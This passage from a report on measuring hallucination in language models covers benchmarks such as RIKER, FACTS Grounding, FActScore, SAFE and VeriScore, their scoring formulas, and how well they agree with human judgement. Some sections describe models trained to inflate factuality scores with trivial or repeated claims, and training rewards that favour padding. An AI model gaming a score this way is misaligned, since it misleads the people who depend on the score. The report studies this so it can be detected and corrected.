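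Such a severe difficulty filter would also raise the share of items with wrong answers, but three independent annotators then checked every remaining item against the web. They confirmed the answer, checked that the question had only one, and found a Wikipedia page that supported it. If a small correction was enough to fix a faulty item, they made it and another annotator reviewed the result. Otherwise the item was removed. For the part of the suite that tests search use, the team kept an item only if all three annotators judged the answer correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years.

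At five minutes per check, having three people check each of 1,000 items this way would take 250 hours in total. In a field like medicine, the checkers would also have to be experts, since a web search may not settle whether a dose is right for a particular patient. An organisation that can't afford this could have experts check a random sample of perhaps 200 items to estimate how many of the rest are wrong.

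### Documents from known facts: RIKER

Checking answers is hardest when they depend on long documents. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compare subtle errors in answers about long texts to needles in a haystack that even vigilant annotators may miss. One way to avoid this problem is to decide on the facts before creating the documents.

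*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) describes RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), a method that generates documents from a database of invented facts. To create a collection of leases, for example, a program first fills the database with landlords, tenants, addresses, dates and rents, and records which clauses each lease contains and which it lacks. The program then inserts these facts into templates, varying the tone, section order and standard wording so that the leases do not all look alike. Because no language model writes the text, none can introduce an error that the database doesn't record.

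The facts also have to be consistent across documents, and Roig calls such a consistent set of facts a Coherent Simulated Universe. If a program wrote a hundred staff evaluations independently, the same department might have a different manager in each, and nobody could say which manager gave the most evaluations that quarter. With a consistent database, a query returns the answer to such a question.

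There are twelve levels of question, which fall into the groups below. The examples are invented.

| What the question needs | Example | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| One document | What monthly rent does Finch Bakery pay Harlow Estates? | $4,200 |
| Several documents | How much rent was due on all of Harlow Estates' leases in March 2024? | The total from the database |
| Recognising that an entity does not exist | What rent does Marlow Dental pay? (There is no such tenant.) | The documents do not mention this tenant |
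| Recognising that a detail is missing | What pet deposit does Finch Bakery's lease require? (It has no such clause.) | The lease does not specify one |

The last two rows test for fabrication. If a model names a rent for Marlow Dental, it has invented the figure, and a judge can tell without interpreting a source. Such tests are hard to write for real archives because someone has to check that the tenant appears in none of the documents. PhantomBench, the study of nonexistent concepts, applies a similar idea to a model's general knowledge.

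Changing the random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices) produces new names and amounts, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. An organisation could therefore repeat the test with new documents for each new model.

### How often models invent an answer

Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026) applies the method to 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model received the documents directly in its input, at lengths of 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 English words), 128,000 tokens and 200,000 tokens if it could handle them. Roig used four temperature settings and ran each configuration eight times.

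The study's fabrication rate is the percentage of probes on which a model invents an answer. It measures groundedness, since answers are judged only by whether the documents contain the information. These are the lowest rates, in percent, that selected models reached at any temperature. A dash means that Roig did not run the model at that length.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
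|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50 | 56.67 | – |

GLM 4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the best result at 1.19%. The median model invented an answer to about a quarter of the probes even at the shortest length. Only eleven models, not including GLM 4.5, were tested at 200,000 tokens, and all of them were above 10%.

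In the table, GLM 4.6 does as well as Qwen3 Next at 32,000 tokens but fails seven probes in ten at 200,000. A test on short documents would have missed this, so an organisation should test with as much text as the deployed system will supply. For a system that retrieves only a few pages per question, the results at 32,000 tokens are more relevant.

A model can be good at finding facts in documents and still invent answers. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, but GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3% of the probes and Llama 3.1 70B invented answers to 50%. Many tests of document question answering would miss this difference because they contain only questions that the documents can answer.

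A fabrication rate is the share of probes for which a model invents an answer, but most users' questions do have an answer in the documents. If 4% of employees' questions concern something that the documents lack, a model with a fabrication rate of 25% will invent answers to a quarter of those, or 1% of all questions. An organisation needs to estimate that share from its own records before it can use the published rates.

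### The effect of temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. Many users set it to zero for factual work, which Roig argues can do harm. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, a temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60%, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%.

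The second figure, 53%, is not evidence that raising the temperature generally reduces fabrication. Roig compared a temperature of zero with three other settings (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) and counted a win for higher temperature whenever any of the three did best. If temperature made no difference, one of them would do best by chance about 75% of the time. The differences in overall accuracy were also small, typically about two points at 32,000 tokens.

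The evidence that temperature affects endless repetition is much stronger. With long documents, some models repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, far more often at a temperature of zero than at higher ones. The share of these replies fell steadily from 14% at zero to 2% at 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens, and from 2.6% to 0.05% for GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens. Someone deploying a model on long documents should try several temperatures and count failed replies as well as false ones.

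Roig also compared chips from three makers and found that the choice of chip had almost no effect on overall accuracy. One large model's fabrication rate was 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of chip, so differences of two or three points between models mean little.

### What template documents leave out

Real archives are messier than RIKER's. A company may hold two contradictory versions of a policy, a scanned contract with a line missing, or an email that changes a price without naming the product. Staff use abbreviations that no document explains. RIKER's templates vary only the tone, structure and standard wording, and its database guarantees that the documents never disagree. A high score therefore does not show how a system handles contradictions or outdated files.

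Roig calls success on the test necessary but not sufficient, arguing that a system that can't extract known facts from synthetic documents will also fail on real ones. This is probably true of simple lookups. For questions across many documents, leases built from the same templates might be harder to tell apart than those in a real archive, and a poor score would then understate how well the system handles real documents.

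RIKER's documents are artificial, but the errors are genuine because the models make them unprompted. In some datasets, researchers have told a model to write false answers on purpose, and Chen and colleagues show that such errors are far easier to detect. A detector they trained scored 99.6 out of 100 on a dataset of deliberate errors, but only 66 to 69 on errors that models had made naturally.

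Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to enterprises and so has a commercial interest in how companies choose and test models. Roig acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the results with another method. The study covers only English and only open-weight models available in late 2025, so it gives no figures for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

### Long answers about a supplied document: FACTS Grounding

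RIKER's questions have short answers, but many deployed systems write summaries and explanations, which the grounding test in the FACTS suite covers. Each item in that test contains a real web document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request written by a person that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents come from fields such as finance, law, medicine and retail. The writers avoided requests that require expert knowledge or mathematics, so the test is easier in that respect than much professional work.

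Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, act as judges. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

With that rule alone, a model could score well by writing almost nothing. For example, it might answer a question about why a company's revenue fell by saying only that the company faced challenges, which is grounded but useless. The judges therefore also decide whether each response properly addresses the request, and they fail any response that doesn't.

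Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in the December 2025 results, at 74%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69%, although it did 13 points better on the closed-book questions. A newer model can therefore do worse in a system that works from documents.

The best score in the table, 74%, can occur when far fewer than 26% of claims are unsupported. Suppose a response contains 20 claims, each with a 98.5% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are supported is 0.985²⁰, or about 74%. An error rate of 1.5% per claim would therefore be enough to produce that score, even if every response addressed the request.

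The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. GPT-5 passed about a third of the responses that people had rated ungrounded and failed about a quarter of the grounded ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the ungrounded ones (rates calculated from the published figures). The two judge models also rank second and third. That may be because they are good at the task, but models tend to favour their own output, which is why the team used two judges. The scores are useful for telling strong models from weak ones on document-based tasks, but not for estimating how often a model's responses contain an error.

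### What each approach can establish

The right choice depends mainly on whether the deployed system will have documents to work from and whether the organisation wants an error rate or a list of weaknesses.

| Approach | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Question agent with selected sources, as in AA-Omniscience | Which model recalls more of a field's hard facts without documents | The error rate on ordinary questions, or how a system with documents will do |
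| Questions from the organisation's own files, as in *YourBench* | How well a system answers questions about those files, once someone has checked the items | Whether the files are true, or whether users will ask such questions |
| Search for hard topics, as in AutoBencher | Topics on which a model is unexpectedly weak | An average error rate |
| Invented facts and template documents, as in RIKER | How often a model invents missing information, and how this changes with document length | How a system copes with contradictory, outdated or badly written documents |
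| Human-written requests about real documents, as in FACTS Grounding | Which models stay closer to a document in long answers | The share of false statements, or performance on the organisation's own documents |

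## How are long answers checked claim by claim?

Most chat assistants write answers of several sentences or paragraphs, which often mix true and false statements. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained both supported and unsupported information, so marking whole sentences right or wrong loses much of the detail. They instead split each answer into claims and checked every claim against a trusted source. Most later methods follow the same general approach.

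Suppose a hospital asks a model about metformin and gets this answer: "Metformin is a drug for type 2 diabetes. It lowers blood sugar mainly by reducing the glucose that the liver releases, and US regulators approved it in 1985. Most people will be happy with it." A claim checker handles it in five steps:

1. Split the answer. A language model divides it into four claims, one each about the drug's use, how it works, its approval and people's satisfaction.
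2. Make each claim understandable alone. "It lowers blood sugar" becomes "Metformin lowers blood sugar".
3. Drop what nobody can check. The remark about being happy is too vague, so three claims remain.
4. Find evidence for each claim, in a fixed collection of texts or through a web search.
5. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The first two pass. The third fails, because the approval came in 1994.

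The answer scores two out of three. Each step can go wrong, and the main methods differ in how they carry out the steps.

### FActScore: one topic and one trusted source

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model proposed the claims and annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The score for an answer is its precision:

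precision = supported claims / all claims

A system's FActScore is the average precision of its answers, leaving out abstentions. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity's search-based system 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Medicine is harder, because a wrong dose matters more than a wrong approval date and two guidelines may disagree.

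Human checking cost about $4 per answer, so the team also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. They report an error rate below 2%, measured as the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole system. The share of misjudged claims can be much higher because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. No single variant stayed below 2% for all three systems. The variant that came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 points for Perplexity. A tester with a new system and no human labels cannot know which variant to trust, and Min and colleagues advise running the best two.

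### SAFE and LongFact: more topics and web search

In 2024, Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks the answers. SAFE looks for evidence with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites claims that contain vague references, which FActScore did not do, and discards claims it classifies as irrelevant. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, describes web search as a compromise between accuracy, accessibility and timeliness. Timeliness could matter a great deal in a field like tax law.

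*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) points out that SAFE's developers compared its verdicts with those of human annotators only on the FActScore biographies. This comparison can show that SAFE reproduces human judgements about people's birthplaces and careers, but not that it would do so for legal or medical answers. Even for biographies, disagreements are hard to interpret because FActScore's annotators consulted Wikipedia while SAFE searches the web, so both verdicts may be right given the evidence each used.

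Song and colleagues also criticised how SAFE splits answers. It extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", and it turned one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims. Three annotators compared SAFE's claims with those from the team's own method and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the team left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. That check might have removed some of the worst claims, though they found that it also removes good ones.

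### VeriScore and VERIFY: checking only what can be checked

VeriScore, a method proposed by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim must describe a single event or state and include any necessary details of time, place or condition. The software processes each sentence with its neighbours so that it can replace pronouns during extraction, and it skips advice, opinions and fiction. It then uses each claim as a search query and checks the claim against up to ten results.

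Checking 400 GPT-4o answers with commercial models cost $1,038, so the team trained open models to do the same work. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor.

The team scored 16 models on six kinds of prompt. GPT-4o had the best average, but the much smaller Mistral-7B came first on prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, scoring 54.8 against GPT-4o's 51.5. That lead may be due to chance, since there were only 50 prompts of each kind. Still, the rankings differed enough between kinds of prompt that a model's score on biographies is weak evidence of how it will do on other tasks.

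Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *FactBench* from real conversations. It contains 1,000 prompts on 150 topics, from travel plans to medical questions. The researchers chose prompts that models had answered badly, so, as with AA-Omniscience, error rates are higher than ordinary users would see.

Their checker, VERIFY, first labels each part of an answer as a fact, a claim, an instruction, a disclaimer or something else, and checks only the facts and claims. It uses the whole answer to fill in missing context, refines its search query over five rounds, and then chooses between "supported", "unsupported" and "undecidable". To pick the prompts, the team used a hallucination score:

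H = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(all checkable claims)

The square root makes long answers with many errors stand out. An answer with 4 unsupported claims out of 16 scores 1, while one with 16 out of 64 scores 2, although a quarter of the claims are unsupported in both. This makes H useful for finding troublesome prompts, but it is not an error rate.

### Precision, F1@K and the length of an answer

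A model can achieve high precision by saying very little. F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced with SAFE, also rewards a model for giving enough supported claims. If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

P = S / T

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall (R). Suppose a cautious model gives 6 claims, all supported, while a more informative one gives 30, of which 21 are supported:

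| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 6 of 6 | 21 of 30 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| F1@6 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| F1@20 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| F1@40 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

The short answer has higher precision, and the long one has a higher F1@20. If K is 8 or lower, the short answer has the higher F1@K too. The long answer contains nine unsupported claims, which may be tolerable in a history lesson but not in advice on medicines.

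Researchers choose K in different ways. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims across all tested models, which ranged from 11 to 32 across their prompt sets. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is lower. *FactAlign* (2024) sets K at 100 and asks models for as much detail as possible. F1@K scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

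A median K also depends on which models are compared. Adding a few that give long answers raises K and lowers the scores of models that give short ones, even though their answers have not changed. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that this could change F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. An organisation would do better to fix K in advance, for instance by having experts count the facts that a good answer to a typical question needs.

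F1@K counts claims regardless of their importance. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but not how she came to the throne. An answer about a drug could likewise reach K claims by describing the drug's history, yet omit its main warning.

Length affects both measures. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer answers. A newer version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and an older one 56.0, largely because the newer one wrote about 9 sentences per answer instead of 16. Precision tends to fall as answers get longer. Min and colleagues found that, in all three systems they studied, claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. They suggest that models mention well-known facts first and that early errors lead to later ones. Later studies, including *How Does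 Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), also found more errors in longer answers. A tester should therefore ask for answers as long as those users will get, and report the number of claims next to either score.

### A full domain test: SciFactCheck

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* introduced SciFactCheck in June 2026. It is a closed-book test with 2,500 prompts, 500 in each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities.

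For the first four fields, the researchers collected survey papers with more than 100 citations. A language model extracted the main concept from each title and abstract, and one researcher reviewed the results. For arts and humanities, they used articles from an encyclopedia of philosophy. Each model wrote a paragraph of about 200 words on every concept, then listed references in reply to a second prompt.

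The 18 models were seven with extra training on scientific text, the seven general models they were based on, two other general open models and two commercial ones.

They checked the paragraphs in two ways. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, looked for support in the survey paper behind the prompt. VeriScore searched the web, with K set at 19. Because VeriScore is expensive, only eight models went through both checks, including these three pairs:

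| General model → scientific version | OpenFActScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.594 → 0.549 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar-8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.604 → 0.629 |
| Tulu-2-70B → SciTulu-70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.662 → 0.653 |

Overall, the scientific models did worse on both measures, with medians three to five points lower. OpenFActScore was clearly lower for the scientific model in five of the seven pairs and hardly changed in the two Tulu pairs. OpenScholar scored below its base model on OpenFActScore but above it on VeriScore, so a buyer's choice between them would depend on the checker used. The researchers think OpenScholar's retrieval-based design explains its higher VeriScore.

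The result for references was more consistent. The researchers looked up each cited title in CrossRef, a register of publications, and all seven scientific models scored lower for valid references than their base models. This check shows only that a publication exists, not whether it supports the paragraph.

Across the six models with complete results on every measure, the correlation between OpenFActScore and VeriScore was only 0.22, where 1 would mean the scores rise and fall together perfectly. The researchers attribute this mainly to the different evidence the checkers use. The same model extracted the claims for both, so claim extraction cannot explain the low correlation. However, the result does not isolate the effect of the evidence, because the checkers also used different models to judge support and different formulas. OpenFActScore measures precision with a penalty for short answers,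 and VeriScore uses F1@K.

The researchers then ran a pilot with human annotators, two per field, all with at least a bachelor's degree in it. The annotators received 958 claims by two of the models and decided whether each was a scientific claim worth checking and, if so, whether the reference material supported it:

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, whether a claim is worth checking | 77% | 0.29 |
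| Two annotators, whether a claim is supported | 72% | 0.30 |
| VeriScore and annotators | 69% | 0.27 |
| OpenFActScore and annotators | 61% | 0.05 |

Cohen's kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. VeriScore did almost as well as a second person, but its advantage over OpenFActScore may be partly artificial because the annotators relied mainly on search results that VeriScore had found. The pilot also used the highest- and lowest-scoring concepts in each field, so its figures may not hold for more typical concepts.

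The low agreement between people is partly due to vague wording. Both annotators thought that "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size" was worth checking. They disagreed about "Silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants", which does not specify what the coatings are superior to. Agreement on whether claims were supported was highest in the life sciences, with a kappa of 0.57, and close to chance in arts and humanities, at 0.06. A hospital can therefore expect clearer results than a publisher of philosophy books, but it should still run its own pilot.

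### Trivial, repeated and irrelevant claims

All supported claims count equally, so a model can raise its score by stating the obvious. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the open model Mistral-7B to do this, and trained it separately to repeat easy facts in different words. They also developed a remedy, named CORE like the paper. The table gives precision in percent:

| Mistral-7B's answers | FActScore, biographies | With CORE | SAFE, medical questions | With CORE |
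|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 71.3 |
| Obvious statements | 83.0 | 36.2 | 83.6 | 4.2 |
| Repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 | 87.3 | 1.8 |

CORE filters the claims before the checker looks for evidence. It gives each claim a weight,

weight = −log P(claim | obvious statements about the topic)

so a claim that follows from "this person exists" gets almost nothing. It then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. If an answer contains both "Collins was a pilot" and "Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11", only one of them counts.

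The filter relies on models that classify whether one statement implies another, and their errors carry over into the score. It also lowered the scores of the ordinary medical answers by 12 points, and the paper has no human labels to show whether that drop was warranted.

True but irrelevant statements cause a similar problem. FActScore's annotators had a separate label for these, but VeriScore credits them. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in about two fifths of the long answers they tested. Removing it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general factual questions. These drops are upper limits, because people agreed with only 55% of the removals.

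Padding becomes a serious risk when developers use a claim checker to train a model. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with five published methods meant to improve factuality. One method rewarded supported claims with little regard for relevance, and answers with more padding earned higher rewards. An organisation should therefore ask whether a vendor trained its model against the same kind of score.

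### True claims that add up to a false answer

Checking claims one at a time can miss errors in how they fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley that mixes the lives of a swimmer and an American football player of that name. Wikipedia supports each claim in it for one man or the other, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%. A medical answer could mix facts about two drugs with similar names in the same way.

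That paper's remedy, D-FActScore, groups claims by the person they describe before checking them. On biographies of people with ambiguous names, it gave scores 8% to 16% lower than FActScore. Grouping helps with mistaken identity but not with other connections between claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence that he won and that he had this reputation does not establish that the victory solidified it.

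Larger claims keep such connections but are harder to verify. Two methods from August 2026 are intended as compromises. *ElementCheck* (2026) adjusts the size of the unit it checks to the claim's complexity. *TriQua* (2026) splits a claim into a basic statement and its qualifiers and checks each part. Its developers admit that this approach can be too strict, and they tested it mainly on biographies, where claims are comparatively simple.

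Another method marks the false words in an answer without splitting it into claims. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared detectors that do this on 6,461 examples from six kinds of task. Its F1 score combines the share of a detector's marked words that annotators had also marked with the share of annotators' marks that the detector found. LettuceDetect, a detector trained on one of the benchmark's datasets, scored 0.83 on document questions from that dataset but 0.20 on biographies. GPT-5 mini, which was only given instructions, scored more consistently, between 0.40 and 0.60 on every task. At that level, a detector can help a human reviewer find suspicious passages but is too inaccurate to measure an error rate without human correction.

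### Missing evidence counted as falsehood

Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 2.8%. The other 42% remained undecided, usually because the results did not cover some part of the claim. For example, one claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but no result covered both the stuffed tigers and the era.

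VeriScore puts contradicted and undecided claims into one category, "unsupported". On these figures, 45% of claims were unsupported, but the share that were false could be anywhere from about 3% to 45%, so calling every unsupported claim false could greatly overstate the error rate. Amatya and colleagues found a similar bias when two of them labelled 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

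VERIFY's "undecidable" label separates undecidable claims from unsupported ones, which can change the interpretation of a result. On FactBench's hardest prompts, Llama 3.1 405B had slightly lower precision than the 70-billion-parameter version, even though a smaller share of its claims was unsupported. Its precision was lower because it had the largest share of undecidable claims of the four models, mainly from using words like "solid" and "well-known". Precision counts both unsupported and undecidable claims against the model, so the label helps only if the tester reports undecidable claims separately.

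When a checker finds no evidence, it can also fall back on its own language model's memory, as Factcheck-GPT does. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared Factcheck-GPT with VERIFY on claims that two annotators had labelled. Factcheck-GPT was generally more accurate on individual claims, while VERIFY's scores for whole answers followed the human scores more closely. The fallback is risky for recent facts. It also checks one language model's claims against another's memory, and the two models may share the same errors.

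The safest approach for a deployment decision is to publish the shares of contradicted and undecided claims separately and have experts examine a sample of the undecided ones.

### The choice of evidence

Different checking methods can give the same model very different scores. On FactBench's hardest prompts, GPT-4o's precision was 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with VERIFY and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. The methods differ in how they split answers into claims as well as in the evidence they use, so the evidence explains only part of the gap.

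To isolate the effect of the evidence source, Amatya and colleagues took biography claims they had checked against the web and checked them again against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produce long answers, and their ranking changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported.

*FactAlign* seems to contradict this. It replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE and reported very little effect, with correlations of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. But a correlation stays high if every score falls by a similar amount, so it cannot rule out a large drop in precision. *FactAlign* also used a retriever that covered Wikipedia as a whole, while Amatya and colleagues used a single article per person. Wikipedia may be good enough for comparing models on general topics, but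 it is less suitable for estimating an error rate.

The web has the opposite weakness, because a false claim that enough people repeat online could pass. In SciFactCheck, VeriScore found most of its evidence on scientific sites, but for arts and humanities its most frequent source was Facebook.

The SciFactCheck paper recommends using several measures with different evidence sources and calls for checkers that use curated scholarly texts. Fan and colleagues check the sources the model cites instead of running a general search. A hospital could use its own approved guidelines as the evidence, which would fit Min and colleagues' principle that a test should use a source its users trust. The result would then measure how well those guidelines support the model's answers.

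## Do generated tests agree with human judgement?

An organisation that has generated a test from its own documents still needs evidence that the results mean what they appear to mean. The usual evidence is a comparison with human judgement, but researchers use that phrase for three different things:

- Items. Do knowledgeable people agree that the reference answers are right and that the false variants are false?
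- Scores. Do models that do badly on the test also make more false statements when they write freely?
- Rankings. Does the test put systems in the same order as a test written by people?

Sound questions, accurate error rates and correct rankings don't guarantee one another. A test could have a thousand flawless questions about the dates of statutes, but the score might be a poor guide to how often a model misstates the law in a memo. A test in which 10% of the reference answers are wrong would overstate every system's error rate, but it could still rank the systems well, because the bad items lower each system's score by about the same amount.

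### Are the items sound?

Muhlgay and colleagues checked samples from all three FACTOR tests by hand:

| Test | Items sampled | False variants checked | Really false | Fluent | Self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 138 | 414 | 97.6% | 94.0% | 87.4% |
| News | 100 | 300 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 87.3% |
| Expert answers | 80 | 240 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 83.8% |

Each item has three variants that should be false, so small error rates add up. If the errors occur at random, 5% to 7% of items contain a variant that isn't false, and a model can lose the point on those items for preferring a true sentence.

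The lowest figures are for self-consistency. The paper gives the example "They got married in 2010 and divorced in 2017". If the variant moves the divorce to 2009, a reader who has never heard of the couple can reject it, because the divorce would come before the marriage. On the same assumption of randomness, about a third of the Wikipedia and news items and two fifths of the expert items contain at least one self-contradictory variant.

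Self-contradictory variants have a fairly small effect on scores. Someone who rejected all of them and guessed among the remaining sentences would get about 29% on the Wikipedia test and 30% on the expert test, instead of 25%. This can't explain scores of 56% or more, but it could distort a comparison between two models a few points apart if one is better at spotting contradictions.

Checks of generated questions have found somewhat more errors. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had an open OpenAI model write questions from six textbooks, then reviewed 120 of them by hand. They judged 111 to be fully correct, an error rate of 7.5%, though with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. The textbook fully supported only 104. In most of the others, the model added correct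 information that wasn't in the book or wrote a question that made sense only with the book open.

One of the rejected answers shows how easily a reviewer can confuse whether an answer is true with whether the source supports it. The model had written that the protective layer on stainless steel is chromium oxide. The reviewers marked this as incorrect because the textbook mentions only "an oxide layer". The layer is chromium oxide, so the answer was true but not supported by the textbook. Reviewers need to know whether they are judging truth or support from the source.

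The error rate also depends on how strict the annotators are. In *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had two annotators rate 110 question-answer pairs that a model had written from web pages. The annotators rated 98.2% of the reference answers acceptable, meaning at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, but only 90.9% free of hallucination. They agreed moderately on correctness, with a kappa of 0.47, so a single annotator's count would be uncertain.

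Depending on the tool and the criteria, then, something like 2% to 15% of generated items have a flaw.

### Does the score predict false statements in free writing?

Muhlgay and colleagues also tested whether FACTOR results predict what a model writes. They used GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B, the pair that perplexity and FACTOR rank differently. The experiment had five steps:

1. Take a true sentence and one false variant, and identify the fact that the edit changed, such as that Donne became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu.
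2. Record whether the model gave the true sentence the higher mean log-probability.
3. Cut the sentence just before the edit, so that the model receives the start of the article followed by "After completing his term, he".
4. Have the model continue the text three times.
5. Mark each continuation as true, false or neutral about the fact. A neutral continuation doesn't address it.

For each model, the researchers sampled 100 pairs that it had ranked correctly and 100 that it had ranked wrongly, which gave 1,200 continuations in total. They discarded 14.5% of the samples, either because the text was malformed or because the variant didn't really contradict the original. These are the results in percent:

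| Model | Sentence the model preferred | Neutral | True | False | True, leaving out neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | True one | 62.4 | 11.3 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-J-6B | False one | 48.8 | 5.4 | 45.8 | 10.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | Overall | 59.5 | 10.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |
| OPT-66B | True one | 54.1 | 21.4 | 24.5 | 46.6 |
| OPT-66B | False one | 55.1 | 2.1 | 42.8 | 4.6 |
| OPT-66B | Overall | 54.3 | 17.7 | 28.4 | 38.8 |

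The overall rows weight the two groups by how often each occurs in Wiki-FACTOR. OPT-66B had the higher FACTOR score and also generated more factually accurate text, at 38.8% against 24.8%.

The evidence behind those two figures is thinner than 1,200 continuations suggests. About 1,026 remained after the discards, and more than half of those were neutral. That leaves roughly 440 judgements, or a little over 200 per model. (The count is approximate because the published neutral shares are weighted averages.)

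The judgements aren't independent either, because three continuations share each item. If a model strongly associates Donne with some other office, all three will probably repeat the mistake. The 14-point gap between the models has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way if every judgement is treated as independent. If the three continuations always agreed, the margin would be about 17 points, and chance could explain the gap.

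The differences within each model are better evidence. OPT-66B wrote the truth about ten times as often on facts where it had ranked the true sentence above the false one as on the others. For GPT-J-6B, it was about three times as often. Both differences hold even under the pessimistic assumption about shared items, though GPT-J-6B's barely does. For these models, ranking a true sentence above a false one is clearly related to writing the truth about the same fact.

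The study compared only two models, too few to establish how closely FACTOR accuracy tracks truthfulness across models in general. With two models, a random ranking would have matched the human marks half the time. The study also doesn't provide a way to convert a FACTOR score into a rate of false statements. Both models predate 2023 and had no instruction tuning, and all the facts came from Wikipedia. The models started writing mid-sentence, right where the fact was due, which is unlike answering a user's question. Muhlgay and colleagues write that sensitive deployments still require human evaluation.

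More recent work with other kinds of test also finds a gap between test answers and longer writing. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tested 16 models on the same factual questions, asked both alone and within more complex requests. It found systematic mismatches between the answers across 600 queries. For example, a model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked directly but get it wrong in an account of his life.

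Changing the answer format alone can shift the error rate a great deal. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on one day's news, with and without answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% in multiple choice and about 70% to 71% in free response, so the error rate more than doubled, but the models' ranking stayed the same. An organisation using the multiple-choice test would have picked the right model but badly underestimated its error rate.

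### Does the test rank systems as a human-written test does?

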